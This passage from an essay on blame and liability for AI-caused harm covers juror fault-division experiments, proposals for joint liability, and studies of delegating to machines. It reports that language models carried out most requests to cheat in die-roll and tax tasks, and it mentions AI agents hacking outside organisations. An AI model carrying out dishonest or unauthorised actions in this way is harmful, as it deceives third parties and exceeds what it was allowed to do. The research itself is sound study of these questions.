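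The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that jurors turned against the victim or the user, because the 73% includes people like P099 who kept the remaining shares in proportion. But keeping them in proportion is not obviously fair, because it makes the author answer for part of what the AI did, which the company was in a much better position to prevent.

Some of these jurors may simply have changed their minds. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. The victim also played some part in the harm in all four stories, and the attention check made this explicit, for example with the statement that the novel would not have leaked if the author had not shared it. The claimant in the running case played no part in the harm, so blame for the false citation would be more likely to shift to the consultant.

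### When jurors know what their percentages cost

Jurors might change how they divide fault if they see that their division would deny a victim compensation. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues told some jurors about rules with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is 50% or more at fault. An on-screen calculator showed the dollar amounts that would result from each division of fault.

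Few jurors crossed a cut-off after learning about it: 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only about rules without a cut-off. Those who did cross rarely mentioned the money. One juror assigned a business owner 50% of the blame for failing to back up his data, then changed this to 49% while giving almost the same reasons, a difference worth $51,000 under the rule the juror had learned about.

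Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care should be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full award from any one of them. Under P033's percentages, if the editor has no money, the author would receive $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000. He still would not recover the $15,000 he lost when his own share of the fault was raised under P033. The company would pay for the editor's fault as well as its own, which seems harsh on a small firm that was only slightly careless. But someone must bear the loss if the editor cannot pay, and the author had less control than the company over what the system learned.

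### Vague orders

Blame also affects what people ask an AI to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with real money in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their first study, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die and earned one to six cents per roll, depending on the number reported. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

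| How people instructed the machine | Honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a six for every two | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | about 15% |

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so moving it a single notch counted as cheating. The main findings held when the researchers instead measured how much people over-reported. Their explanation is that people feel less dishonest when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how.

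Most people at work give AI systems instructions in ordinary language. When participants did this, about a quarter of them asked for some cheating. In the die-rolling task, they did not request significantly more cheating from a language model than from a human. In a second task, which involved declaring earnings for tax, they requested slightly more from the language model. Humans carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% to 95%, depending on the task. Developers have since replaced the models in the experiment, and newer ones may refuse more often.

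These results suggest a problem for any scheme that follows people's instincts about blame. Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 when he left the method to the AI. A sales manager who tells an AI agent to get more customers to renew, and never asks how, could therefore benefit twice, because the vague order makes deception easier to live with and leads other people to blame the manager less. Under the knowledge condition, the manager deserves no such reduction in blame if they should have expected the agent to mislead customers. A human assistant might also have refused to mislead them, so by replacing the assistant, the manager has removed a safeguard and taken on more of the duty to check.

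### Who is doing the judging

People also differ in what they expect from AI when they judge the same mistake. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, gave 48 people stories about a human analyst working with an AI system. The more strongly participants believed that automation works perfectly, the less they blamed the analyst and the more they blamed the AI. Participants who considered themselves AI experts also blamed the AI more, but only after it was clear that something had gone wrong.

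People with high expectations of AI may feel more let down when it fails, which could explain this result. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since someone who thinks the machine is perfect has good reason to suspect the human. A study of 48 people can reliably detect only fairly strong relationships, and other differences between the participants could explain this one. If the result holds up, what happens to the consultant may depend partly on whether the partner who investigates the false citation has great faith in AI.

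### What the invented stories leave out

Vignettes let researchers isolate one detail, and no company would let them randomly assign employees to work with AI and then make a harmful mistake. But in a vignette the facts are mostly given in a paragraph, while in a real firm the people involved argue about them, and the partner who set the deadline may also write the account of what happened.

Participants in the loan studies also faced no consequences, such as losing a job, for accepting responsibility in a questionnaire. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which people said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. Similarly, an employee may sincerely accept responsibility for an AI draft and still not check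 it.

The studies have other limits. All four loan studies concern the same kind of work, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance. But the effect appeared in each study, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors all had a university degree and did not discuss cases with each other, which real jurors must do. A bank robbery by AI is also very different from a false citation, though it is less far-fetched than it used to be. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026.

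### Blame and desert

Experiments on blame, however well designed, cannot show who deserves it. *Owning what one did not make* (2026), a theoretical paper about creative work with AI, distinguishes between whether people feel answerable for a work, whether they are responsible for it, and whom the audience blames. The experiments measure whom the audience blames and, when participants judge themselves, something close to whether they feel answerable.

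Carro and Lagnado found that participants went on blaming humans even when the AI had chosen the crime, and they write that this runs counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. But Matthias argued that sometimes nobody deserves the blame, not that people would stop blaming each other. If a survey found that most parents blamed the careful school secretary for the mistranslated letter, it would not show that she deserved the blame, only that she needed protection from it.

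People's judgements also change for reasons unrelated to what a person deserves. Brown did the same thing whether the story described one AI system or two components, so he deserved the same blame in both versions, but people blamed him almost twice as much in one as in the other.

The judgements do follow a pattern, though. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. In 381 pairs where both parties had caused the harm unintentionally, more of these answers counted against one party than the other, and that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of these pairs. In another 287 pairs, the answers were the same for both parties, but their shares of fault were within ten points of each other in only 37%. Equal answers need not mean equal fault, because one duty can be more serious than another. Still,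 the results suggest that people are better at ranking parties than at giving each an exact percentage, which Colorado's new law will require courts to do.

Any scheme for assigning responsibility has to work with people who judge this way, because they sit on juries and write performance reviews. They also have another reason to hide their own use of AI if they expect colleagues to hold them more responsible for mistakes made with it.

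The way an organisation asks about a mistake could reduce or worsen blame leakage. An incident form that lists only "employee" and "AI tool" offers the same choice as the loan studies and leaves out the person who set the deadline. If the consulting firm later removes the AI from the form because it cannot be disciplined, the AI's share of the blame may shift to the consultant. Before anyone assigns blame, the firm could instead list everyone who made a decision, including the partner and the vendor, and ask what each of them should and could have done. Nobody has yet tested whether such a form would help.
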